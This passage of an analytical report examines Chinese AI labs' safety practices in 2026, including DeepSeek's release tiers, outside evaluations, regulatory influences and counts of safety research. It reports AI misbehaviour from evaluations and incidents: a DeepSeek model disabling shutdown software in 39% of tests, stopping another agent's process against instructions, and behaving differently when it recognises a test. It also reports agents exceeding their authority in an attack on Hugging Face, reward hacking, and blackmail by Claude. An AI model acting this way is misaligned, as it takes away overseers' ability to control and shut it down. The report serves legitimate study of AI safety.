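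This would be a big change for a Chinese lab. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was already testing for these risks internally, but that Chinese companies did not publish such results. Actualno reports that in October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of the models, or about 31.

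### Would withholding weights cost DeepSeek anything?

If DeepSeek withheld a model's weights, customers who need to keep confidential data on their own computers could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Researchers would also have less reason to build on DeepSeek's work.

But withholding weights could also make money for DeepSeek, because companies that wanted its best model would have to buy access from DeepSeek instead of downloading the model or renting it from another provider. If DeepSeek kept an L3 model's weights closed, as Meta did with Muse Wonder, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the Chinese company was worried about cyberattacks or wanted more revenue.

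DeepSeek's losses from withholding its weights are even harder to estimate if Liang is right that the company loses nothing by giving them away. Withholding them would then bring in little revenue, and DeepSeek would mainly lose influence and goodwill.

The L3 rule may also have little effect for some time. Lawfare reported in July that a joint American and British evaluation had found Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 about equal to American frontier models from six months earlier. If the gap is similar in the four risk areas, a DeepSeek model could overtake every open-weight competitor and still be in L2. The chip shortage makes it harder for DeepSeek to reach the frontier, though it could get there sooner in one area, such as cyberattacks.

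When DeepSeek announced the policy, it did not name any model it was withholding. It says in the document that the question is seldom whether to release a model, but through which channel and on what conditions. The company still intends to publish weights, so L2 approvals will probably give outsiders evidence about its priorities earlier than L3 refusals will.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

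DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, to assess its model V4-Pro-0813. Concordia published its report on 25 November, eight days before the policy came out. DeepSeek took some risk of public criticism by using an outside group, though the size of that risk depends on how much control DeepSeek had over the tests and the final text.

The assessment probably came too late to affect the original release. The number in V4.1 Flash-1017 matches its release date, 17 October, so DeepSeek probably released V4-Pro-0813 on 13 August, 15 weeks before Concordia published its assessment. A report at that stage can't stop anyone from downloading weights that are already public, but it can still help customers and improve later models.

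Fangcun AI tested V4.1 Flash-1017 without DeepSeek's involvement. It received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations to check whether agents using the model would go beyond their instructions, avoid human oversight or improperly influence people.

The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including tests involving blackmail and dangerous tools. Fangcun also found that it approached or matched leading closed models in some areas, Global Times reported. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

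A developer can therefore greatly reduce the problem with one instruction. The 39% figure is still worrying, because people should be able to switch off an agent without having told it in advance not to resist. Even 2% could matter for a widely used model. If companies gave 10,000 agents the instruction and then tried to shut them down, about 200 would disable the software at that rate.

In a longer task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it. Fangcun's researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, had described the same kind of failure in general terms, but Fangcun measured it in a named, widely used Chinese model. In the week after its release, the model was the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies'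 models.

The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and Fangcun cautioned that it might behave differently in normal use. It could resist shutdown more often, just as Claude blackmailed more often when Anthropic suppressed Claude's recognition that it was being tested. It could also resist less often, since a model that thinks a shutdown is only an exercise might treat the software as a puzzle to solve.

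Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API from 4 to 25 October. The model came out on the 17th, so Fangcun had at most nine days to test that version. Because it tested the hosted service rather than the downloaded weights, its results may not apply to the model without whatever safeguards DeepSeek uses on its servers.

Fangcun has a commercial interest in such findings, but its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that the problems were common across the industry. This points to a weakness in DeepSeek's tiers. If every open-weight model resists being shut down, a new model that resists slightly less often might fall into L1. DeepSeek would then have to catch the problem in its ordinary safety assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

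### Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In a staged release, a company usually gives access to a limited group or offers a hosted service before releasing the model more widely. With an open-weight model, this leaves time to find faults before people download copies that the company can't recall. A long delay that depended on safety results would be much better evidence of Zhipu's priorities than a short one for ordinary technical checks, which would do little harm to its business.

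In October, the newsletter also reported limits on the offensive cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with similar reductions. A developer can try to reduce these abilities by leaving examples of attacks out of the training data or by training the model to refuse harmful requests. People who download the weights can often undo the refusals with a little further training, but teaching the model skills it never learned takes more work.

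These changes can also make a model less useful for defence, because security teams need many of the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do. If Chinese companies weaken their models' security skills, they may lose users like Hugging Face, which turned to Chinese AI during the July attack.

A company that didn't care about catastrophe might still accept that loss to avoid trouble with regulators. China introduced new AI export controls in the autumn of 2026. Concordia's newsletter said they would not end open-weight releases, but a company might still prefer to publish a model that was less useful to foreign hackers. Outsiders could find out how much the companies gave up by comparing the new models with earlier versions on both attack and defence, then testing how easily further training restored the missing abilities.

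Weaker hacking skills would also limit the damage from an agent that escaped its operators' control, but they would not make the agent more likely to obey a shutdown command. A Concordia report in May had found that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitored, while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

### How costly the steps are

| Step | Assessment | Evidence to look for |
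|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's department and ten hires | Cheap so far | Continued hiring; a launch that the department delays |
| ByteDance's promise of resources | Cheap | A stated amount of computing power and records of its use |
| DeepSeek's ethics committee | Cheap | A release that it refuses or changes |
| DeepSeek's release tiers | Too early to judge | Weights withheld at a clear cost to the company |
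| DeepSeek's commissioned assessment | Too early to judge | Changes to later models; outside tests completed before release |
| Zhipu's staged release | Too early to judge | The length of the delay and what Zhipu required before each stage |
| Weaker cyber abilities in Moonshot's, Alibaba's and Tencent's models | Probably costly, by an unknown amount | Lost performance on security work that customers pay for |

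Fangcun's test is not in the table because DeepSeek did not take part in it. The test provides evidence about how DeepSeek's model behaves, but not about what the company would give up for safety.

DeepSeek's next general-purpose model should be the first check on its new policy. The model card should summarise the results in all four risk areas and explain why DeepSeek approved the release. If DeepSeek publishes the weights, outsiders can repeat some of the tests without DeepSeek's filters and compare the results.

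## Whether American safety practice changed Chinese labs

ByteDance's alignment department and DeepSeek's release rules both resemble earlier practices at American labs. Anthropic's leaders have long predicted that competitors would copy good safety practice, so they could claim some credit if Chinese labs were copying Anthropic's. But Chinese regulators, European law and the accidents of 2026 were also putting pressure on labs to make similar changes.

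### How a race to the top should work

Anthropic lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its company values. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said this meant pushing other companies to do the right thing "by setting an example". He illustrated this with Anthropic's interpretability work, which had attracted some researchers to the company. He encouraged them to tell the employers they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Other companies then started interpretability teams too. Anthropic lost an advantage, but Amodei thought the field had gained.

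The process has three steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. **Competitors see the practice.** They might cite it, or their staff might describe studying it.
2. **Customers, recruits or regulators reward it.** A lab might lose a contract or a job candidate because it lacked the practice, or a regulator might ask for it.
3. **Competitors copy it.** The best evidence would be a lab that adopted a distinctive feature of the practice after the reward appeared and before any law required it.

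In the United States, the third step is fairly easy to find. OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The second step is harder to apply to China. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, so a Chinese bank that prefers Anthropic's safety work can't switch from Doubao to Claude, though customers in other countries can.

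### The Seoul and December 2024 commitments

The earliest case is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The organisers approached several Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu signed at the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* counted three Chinese signatories by spring 2025.

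On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, which the AI Industry Alliance had drawn up. The two texts cover much of the same ground:

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Give resources to dedicated safety teams |
| Testing | Assess risks throughout a model's life; red-team for severe threats | Test rigorously, including by red-teaming |
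| Security | Protect unreleased weights from intruders and insiders | Strengthen data security; secure AI software and hardware |
| Openness | Report capabilities and limits; explain the part outsiders play in assessing risks | Increase transparency and allow outside oversight |
| Research | Study the risks AI poses to society | Study frontier safety, especially for agents and robots |
| Open source | No separate promise | Take suitable safety measures for open-source projects |
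| Intolerable risk | Set thresholds; in the extreme, don't develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |

Singer found identical language in parts of the Chinese and Seoul texts and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. He saw a familiar pattern in which China launches its own version of an international idea before or while joining the original. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

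The last row shows the most important difference. A company that promises to test its models can keep developing them whatever the tests find, while the Seoul signatories promised to decide in advance what would make them stop. Singer suggests that such red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it supported AI.

There is good evidence that the Chinese side had studied American practice. CAICT, the state research institute that works with the alliance, asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and, according to Concordia AI, referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in doing so. A state institute was therefore pointing DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu to American companies' documents as examples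 21 months before DeepSeek published its own policy.

That satisfies the first step and part of the second, because the request came from a body with influence over regulation. The alliance had organised a similar pledge in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could reasonably have expected the same to happen again, but if that was why it signed, it was responding to the Chinese government rather than trying to keep up with Anthropic.

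Outsiders know little about how well the companies complied, because CAICT asked them to report to it, not to the public. DeepSeek seems to have kept at least part of the promise on testing. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that it had run frontier-risk tests without publishing them. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attribute this kind of secrecy to Beijing's cautious approach. If they are right, Chinese companies had a reason to run the tests that American labs ran, but also a reason not to follow those labs in publishing them.

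Almost two years after the companies pledged transparency, SemiAnalysis found published safety results for very few Chinese models, although its count included some models released before the pledge.

The Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published the frameworks they had promised. DeepSeek, which had not signed, published one in December 2026 that included the red lines missing from the Chinese pledge. Signing evidently wasn't enough to make a company write a framework, so something else probably led DeepSeek to write one.

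### Other causes in 2026

Several things happened in 2026 that could have changed Chinese labs' behaviour:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 April | Chinese ministries issue the rule requiring ethics committees |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| Late August | The European Commission asks more than 30 AI companies about their safety measures |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on labs to slow down |
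| 14 September | TC260 releases Governance Framework 3.0 |
| 13 October | The Paper reports ByteDance's alignment department |
| Mid-October | China presents draft export limits on some advanced AI models |
| 20 October | The United States publishes an order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian systems |
| 27 November | News agencies report Estonia's warning against DeepSeek and Qwen |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy |

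The incidents could explain some of the Chinese labs' changes. OpenAI's agents had exceeded their authority, and ByteDance gave its new department the job of preventing agents from doing so. Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent reduced some models' hacking abilities, which also fits this explanation. But the attack doesn't explain why DeepSeek's policy covers biological weapons and manipulation, or why DeepSeek was testing for frontier risks ten months earlier.

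Learning from an American accident is also different from copying an American safety practice, though the two overlap here because OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of what their agents had done. A Chinese engineer could use those accounts to design better tests without thinking either lab had set a good example.

An earlier draft of China's April measures asked companies to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit", according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The final version removed that condition. DeepSeek's committee has almost the same name as the measures, since both use the phrase "AI science and technology ethics". The rule explains why DeepSeek has the committee, but not why it compares its models with frontier models before publishing weights.

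Framework 3.0 may have made it safer for companies to talk about loss of control. Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of the framework and of the spread of agents, and the order of events is consistent with that. DeepSeek had responded to official attention before, when it published an account of how it filters training data while Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry (Chow, *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*). However, DeepSeek attributes its red lines to expert judgement and an "emerging international discussion". If it had mainly wanted to please Chinese regulators, it could have cited their guidance.

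The American and Chinese governments were discussing AI regulation in October but still disagreed on a lot, according to Infostart's *Csúnyán odavágott Kínának az USA AI-ügyben, nem is maradt el a válasz* (2026). If Beijing had wanted its companies to look responsible during the talks, they would probably have acted together, as they did in December 2024. Instead, Zhipu, ByteDance and DeepSeek acted separately, over about three months.

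The draft export limits give DeepSeek a more practical reason to act. It may soon need permission to send its best models abroad, so it has to decide which weights it can publish. A procedure with tiers and a committee would help it decide.

ByteDance's public case for its department suggests the company expected business customers to care about safety. DeepSeek had more trouble with foreign governments. Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic had banned it from official use over security concerns, according to World Journal's *中國AI模型DeepSeek問世1年 各國政府監管措施一覽*. The American order of October 2026 also covers other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's technology.

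Most of these governments were worried about data. Estonia graded 14 AI tools red, yellow or green, and gave DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen a red. According to 經濟通, Estonia graded DeepSeek red because the company processes data in China under Chinese law, gives little information about security, and lacks suitable independent evidence. Google's Gemini and the assistants from Microsoft and the French company Mistral got a green. DeepSeek's policy on biological weapons and loss of control doesn't address where it keeps users' data, though outside tests like the one it commissioned from Concordia might help with the complaint about evidence.

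Foreign buyers reward some kinds of safety, but mostly kinds that an alignment team can't provide. Italy's competition authority had more success with a specific demand when it investigated DeepSeek for not warning users that its answers might be false. It closed the case after the company made legally binding commitments.

### DeepSeek and the European code

European law fits the content of DeepSeek's policy better than any of these. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers should always assess, and DeepSeek chose nearly the same four:

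| DeepSeek, December 2026 | EU Code, July 2025 | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Cybersecurity |
| Chemical and biological risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | AI self-improvement |

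The first two columns differ only in that DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a tracked category in the 2025 version of its framework, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, so that item could have come from an American lab.

Other details suggest European influence. IT之家 quotes DeepSeek as saying that these risks are called either "systemic" or "frontier" risks, and then choosing "systemic", the term in the AI Act. American labs more often write about frontier, severe or catastrophic risks. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and 刘's summary of DeepSeek's definition uses the same three verbs in the same order. DeepSeek also traces risk to a model's abilities, its tendencies, and the resources and setting it has to work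 with, a list similar to the Code's.

DeepSeek could have found much of this in a sample framework that METR, the American evaluation group, wrote for companies to adapt. The METR (2025) version has headings for risk tiers and for "similarly safe or safer models", an idea close to DeepSeek's comparison with models already available. METR also offers the sample in Chinese and links it to the Code's safety chapter. There is no evidence that DeepSeek used it, but a Chinese company that wanted to write a European-style policy could have started from this sample.

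The Code is voluntary, but DeepSeek must follow the AI Act for any model it places on the European market, wherever it trains the model. Heavier duties apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Comprehensive Code Of Practice For General-Purpose AI* says this threshold captures most frontier models.

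A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text) and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model it released in December 2024. By this estimate, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, at 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable.

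Above the threshold, a developer has to test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence doesn't exempt a developer from these duties, which matters a great deal to a company that gives its weights away. The Commission has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026 and sent its requests for information later that month. Some went to Chinese companies, but the Commission has not named them, so DeepSeek may or may not have received one.

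Even if the European explanation is right, American practice may have influenced DeepSeek through the Code. Almost 1,000 participants contributed to it, according to Mondaq, and the Code's central idea, that developers should set risk thresholds before they reach them, had already appeared in Anthropic's 2023 policy and the Seoul commitments. Anthropic could fairly take some credit for that influence, but the process would differ from the one Amodei described to Fridman, because DeepSeek would be responding to a regulator that can fine it.

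### Why a similar name proves little

ByteDance's department has "Preparedness" in its name, an unusual word for this work. ByteDance very likely knew that OpenAI had used the word since 2023 for both a team and its framework.

Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that ByteDance modeled the department on OpenAI's. The chance of ByteDance using the word might be 40% if it did and 5% if it did not. Seeing the name would then raise the reader's estimate to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%.

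The department's name is almost no help in judging whether ByteDance would have created it without OpenAI's example. ByteDance might have already decided to act because of the July attack, and then picked a name that researchers recognised. A familiar name would have been useful because ByteDance was recruiting in California as well as China. That possible use weakly supports the second step in Amodei's account, since it suggests that ByteDance expected good researchers to want this kind of work.

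Amodei's essay on a speed limit can hardly have started the process that led to DeepSeek's policy, even though the policy was published three days after the essay and 刘 discusses the two together. DeepSeek had already set up its committee and commissioned an outside assessment, which came out on 25 November.

Labs can also copy each other's weaker rules. If DeepSeek copied Anthropic's idea of judging a model against those already available, doing so made DeepSeek's policy easier to satisfy.

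### Distrust of Anthropic and OpenAI

Some people at Chinese labs would reject the idea that they are following an American example. One DeepSeek engineer expressed distrust of both Anthropic and OpenAI in a September 2026 post. But one employee's opinion doesn't determine company policy, and a lab can use a competitor's methods while distrusting its motives. Zhou Hongyi accuses American labs of exaggerating for profit, yet he describes loss of control in much the same terms as they do.

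Anthropic's support for chip controls is a more serious obstacle. Some people at the Shanghai conference blamed the controls for weak safety testing in China, and anyone who believes that is unlikely to see Anthropic as a model of concern for safety there.

The resentment has also contributed to at least one departure from Anthropic. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who shares his name with the Tencent researcher, left for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's "anti-China statements" accounted for about 40% of his decision. Amodei's account depends partly on researchers choosing an employer for its safety work, but some Chinese researchers may give more weight to Anthropic's politics.

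Chinese executives therefore have good reason not to credit Anthropic even when they borrow from it, so their silence is poor evidence that they haven't borrowed. CAICT could cite Anthropic's policy in early 2025 without much embarrassment, but a chief executive might find that harder after the disputes that followed. Anthropic also offers Chinese labs little in return. Under Amodei's proposals, a Chinese lab that matched every American safety practice still could not buy the best American chips.

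## What published safety research shows about priorities

By mid-2026 Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 papers a month on frontier AI safety, according to Cognitive Revolution, citing Concordia AI's database. Most of this work comes from universities and state-backed laboratories, so the total could keep rising even if DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba cut their own safety research. A count of published papers is useful evidence of a company's priorities only if it includes just that company's papers and accounts for the company's size.

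### How to count safety papers

Anyone who counts safety papers has to decide which topics qualify. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors made a substantial contribution. Concordia included only research on frontier models, mostly large models and models for scientific work, and accepted that it would miss many relevant papers on smaller ones. It sorted the papers into four kinds of research:

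- **Alignment:** controlling what a model tends to do.
- **Robustness:** making a model harder to trick or disrupt.
- **Systemic safety:** wider problems, such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes.
- **Monitoring:** testing for dangerous abilities, and interpretability.

Some papers fit these categories but have little to do with frontier risk. FLAMES, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, checks whether a model's answers are harmless and whether they reflect Chinese values such as harmony. Several groups, including one at ByteDance, have worked on "unlearning", which removes particular information from a trained model. A company could use it to remove instructions for producing a chemical weapon, or to remove the contents of a banned book.

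Stanford University's AI Index counts papers on "responsible AI", a broader subject that includes bias and governance. By that measure the United States has the largest total for 2019 to 2025, although China's output jumped in 2025, as CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* reports. Stanford counts accepted papers, while Concordia also includes preprints. A count of conference papers would leave out Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge research, one of the best-known pieces of safety research from any American lab, because Anthropic published it on its own website.

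Companies and universities often write papers together, so counting each institution's research requires a rule for dividing credit. Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the people who guided the research. It listed a group as key if one of the group's researchers was among those names on at least three papers. A company that lent two engineers to a professor's project would probably get no credit under this rule. If every institution named on a paper received full credit, the company would get as much as the professor's university.

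Assigning papers to countries is difficult too. Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in China, was one of Concordia's eleven key groups. So was ByteDance's Responsible AI team, but the researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States.

Large companies can also publish more papers than small ones while giving safety a smaller share of their effort. Suppose three labs publish the following in a year, and a quarter of the authors on each shared paper work for the lab:

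| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers employed | 200 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Frontier safety papers written alone | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Frontier safety papers shared with universities | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Content security papers written alone | 0 | 30 | 4 |

The ranking depends on the counting rule:

| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, with full credit for shared ones | 12 | 48 | 30 | B, C, A |
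| Frontier safety only, with full credit | 12 | 18 | 26 | C, B, A |
| Frontier safety only, with credit divided among authors | 9 | 15 | 8 | B, A, C |
| Divided credit per 100 researchers | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2 | A, C, B |

Each lab comes first under at least one counting rule, so each could truthfully advertise itself as the leader. Safety output per researcher is the best guide to priorities because it shows what share of its effort a lab puts into safety. Someone who mainly wants the field to advance might care more that Lab B did the most frontier safety research after sharing credit with its co-authors.

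None of these rules distinguishes a two-year project from a short paper. Concordia tried to judge quality by the lead researchers' awards and citation rankings, but warned that these measures were incomplete and out of date.

### Who publishes the research

Concordia's 2024 report counted nearly 15 Chinese safety papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. Cognitive Revolution gives a 2023 figure of only a couple of papers a month. That figure may refer to the beginning of the year, or Concordia may have changed its database since. Output roughly tripled or quadrupled between the 2024 report and mid-2026.

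The podcast's host estimates that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. The low end would roughly match China's output, and 300 a month would be five or six times as much. The estimate is too rough to show which side is doing more, and it covers all researchers in those countries, not just those at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

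In China, most of the key groups on Concordia's 2024 list were at universities. The report's examples include work by companies too:

| Institution | Published research |
|---|---|
| Peking University | Aligning models with social values; using weaker models to correct stronger ones |
| Tianjin University | Tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (state-backed) | Test questions on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical harm |
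| ByteDance | Unlearning; watermarks for text written by AI |
| Tencent's WeChat AI, with Peking University | Hidden triggers that make agents misbehave |

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, included a ByteDance paper on unlearning in its list of the best safety research of 2023. ByteDance had people doing respected safety work almost three years before Seed announced its alignment department. This makes it more likely that the department will do real research. It also means ByteDance could fill much of the department by moving existing staff, as it planned to do with its Responsible AI team.

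The Shanghai AI Laboratory produced about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. If that share held in mid-2026, the laboratory was publishing five or six a month. Its director, Zhou Bowen, who proposed the 45-degree line, is the last author of one of its safety papers, *R²AI* (2025), so he has supervised safety research as well as given speeches about it. But the laboratory also trains its own InternLM models and has to divide its resources between that work and safety.

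Differences in funding help explain why universities and the state are so prominent in Chinese safety research. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent Chinese groups have almost no money. Charities in China received about $21 billion in donations for all causes in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Foreign non-profits must register with the Chinese authorities or work through an approved partner. A Chinese graduate who wants to study loss of control over AI usually needs a place at a university or a state-backed institute.

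American non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research publish a good deal of safety research, so the American total includes work that no AI company paid for. Comparing the two countries' totals can therefore mislead readers about companies in both.

Much Chinese safety research studies the same problems as American research. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024) is about models that copy themselves, and *Evaluation Faking* (2025) is about models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Cognitive Revolution's host also saw a presentation in Shanghai on removing the parts of a model that hold hazardous knowledge. The host could not find a published version, so a database of papers would miss that project.

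Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June 2026 on reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way its developers did not intend. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the team argued that continued training towards an imperfect goal makes the problem inevitable. The subject is relevant to loss of control, because OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to study it, since customers won't pay for a coding agent that cheats on its tests.

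### Published test results for Chinese models

A company can publish interesting research without telling anyone how safe its own products are. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released its count of safety disclosures for 857 models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The companies had released the models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Reuters reported the results in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*:

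| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| The remaining models | 13 | 1.5% |

The result was available by launch day for only nine of the 31 models. The 13 remaining models presumably came with some safety information that didn't meet SemiAnalysis's definition.

To qualify, a company had to publish a number or a substantial conclusion about a named model. The result could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. According to Arab48, general statements about safe training did not count. DeepSeek, for example, has a public document describing its safety evaluations and attacks on its own models, but the description isn't a test result for any particular model.

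SemiAnalysis also did not apply a result for one model to its other sizes and versions. A company that published one thorough safety report a year would score 100% if it released a single model, but 10% if it released that model in ten sizes. Partly for this reason, SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies on safety by their percentages.

Counting companies instead of models would give a much higher rate of publication. Cognitive Revolution's outline of its China episode has the heading "Five of ten publish safety evaluations", apparently about Chinese developers. Both this and the 3.6% figure could be true, because a company with a hundred models needs to publish only one result to be among the five.

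SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is better evidence about priorities than the percentage, because it doesn't depend on how many small models a company releases. The assessment DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia came out in November, after the count had ended.

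Chinese companies also do safety work that they don't publish. The public doesn't see the registration tests for chatbots, and the state research institute CAICT leaves most models' names out of its published results, as ChinAI shows. So the share of models that nobody tested must be smaller than the 94.9% for which SemiAnalysis found no public disclosure.

The law can also discourage publication. Zhipu had an online list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said all of them were already public. It later removed the list, and its website now says future findings will appear in state databases, Colville reports. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

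Colville found that Chinese labs describe some failures in their technical papers. Agents exploited network access that the labs had left open, and some crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or attacking another organisation. That could mean no such incident happened, or that the lab involved kept it private.

DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that its jailbreak rate was up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek said a separate "risk control system" solved the problem. When researchers at the China Media Project tested DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, they still obtained accurate instructions for making explosives, poisons and drugs.

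DeepSeek's disclosure of a poor score gave critics an easy comparison with its competitors, so it is better evidence of openness than disclosing a good score would have been. It doesn't show that DeepSeek gave the problem much priority, because the company released the model despite the result.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety documents for some major releases, but a fair comparison would have to include their smaller models and apply the launch-day test. Google would fail that test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as would xAI for Grok 4. American labs would probably still do much better on their flagship models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published long reports on dangerous capabilities.

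AI developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's review of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The review links the fall to companies disclosing less about their training data and the size of their models. A lab can therefore publish more safety results while telling outsiders less about the models it tested.

### What the safety index measures

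The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index assesses individual companies, so it avoids some of the problems with national counts. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax are not included.

The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. A score of 4 is an A, 3 is a B, 2 is a C and 1 is a D.

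| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D | D | D− |
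| **Overall** | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D− (0.88) | D− (0.87) | F (0.47) |

Meta placed fourth and xAI seventh, so the American companies did not all finish above the Chinese ones. Mistral, from France, came last.

Zhipu and Alibaba come closest to OpenAI and Google DeepMind on current harms. Scores in that area rely heavily on tests of models' behaviour, though it also covers subjects such as privacy and military use. The gap is much larger for information sharing. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly in the index, and the institute accepts that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

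Small differences in the scores mean very little. Zhipu ranks 0.01 above Alibaba, yet Alibaba's published letter grade is at least as good in every area and better in governance. Zhipu's lead comes from unrounded scores that the letter grades don't show, so it makes more sense to treat the two companies as tied.

Published research is only part of the grade for existential safety. Reviewers also considered a company's strategy, its internal monitoring and its support for outside researchers, so Alibaba's F doesn't mean that it published no safety research. Anthropic got only a D+ despite its work on interpretability. Some reviewers questioned how much that work could achieve, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The institute compiled its evidence on research from a list by AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the labs' safety work, and added newer papers and companies missing from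 the list.

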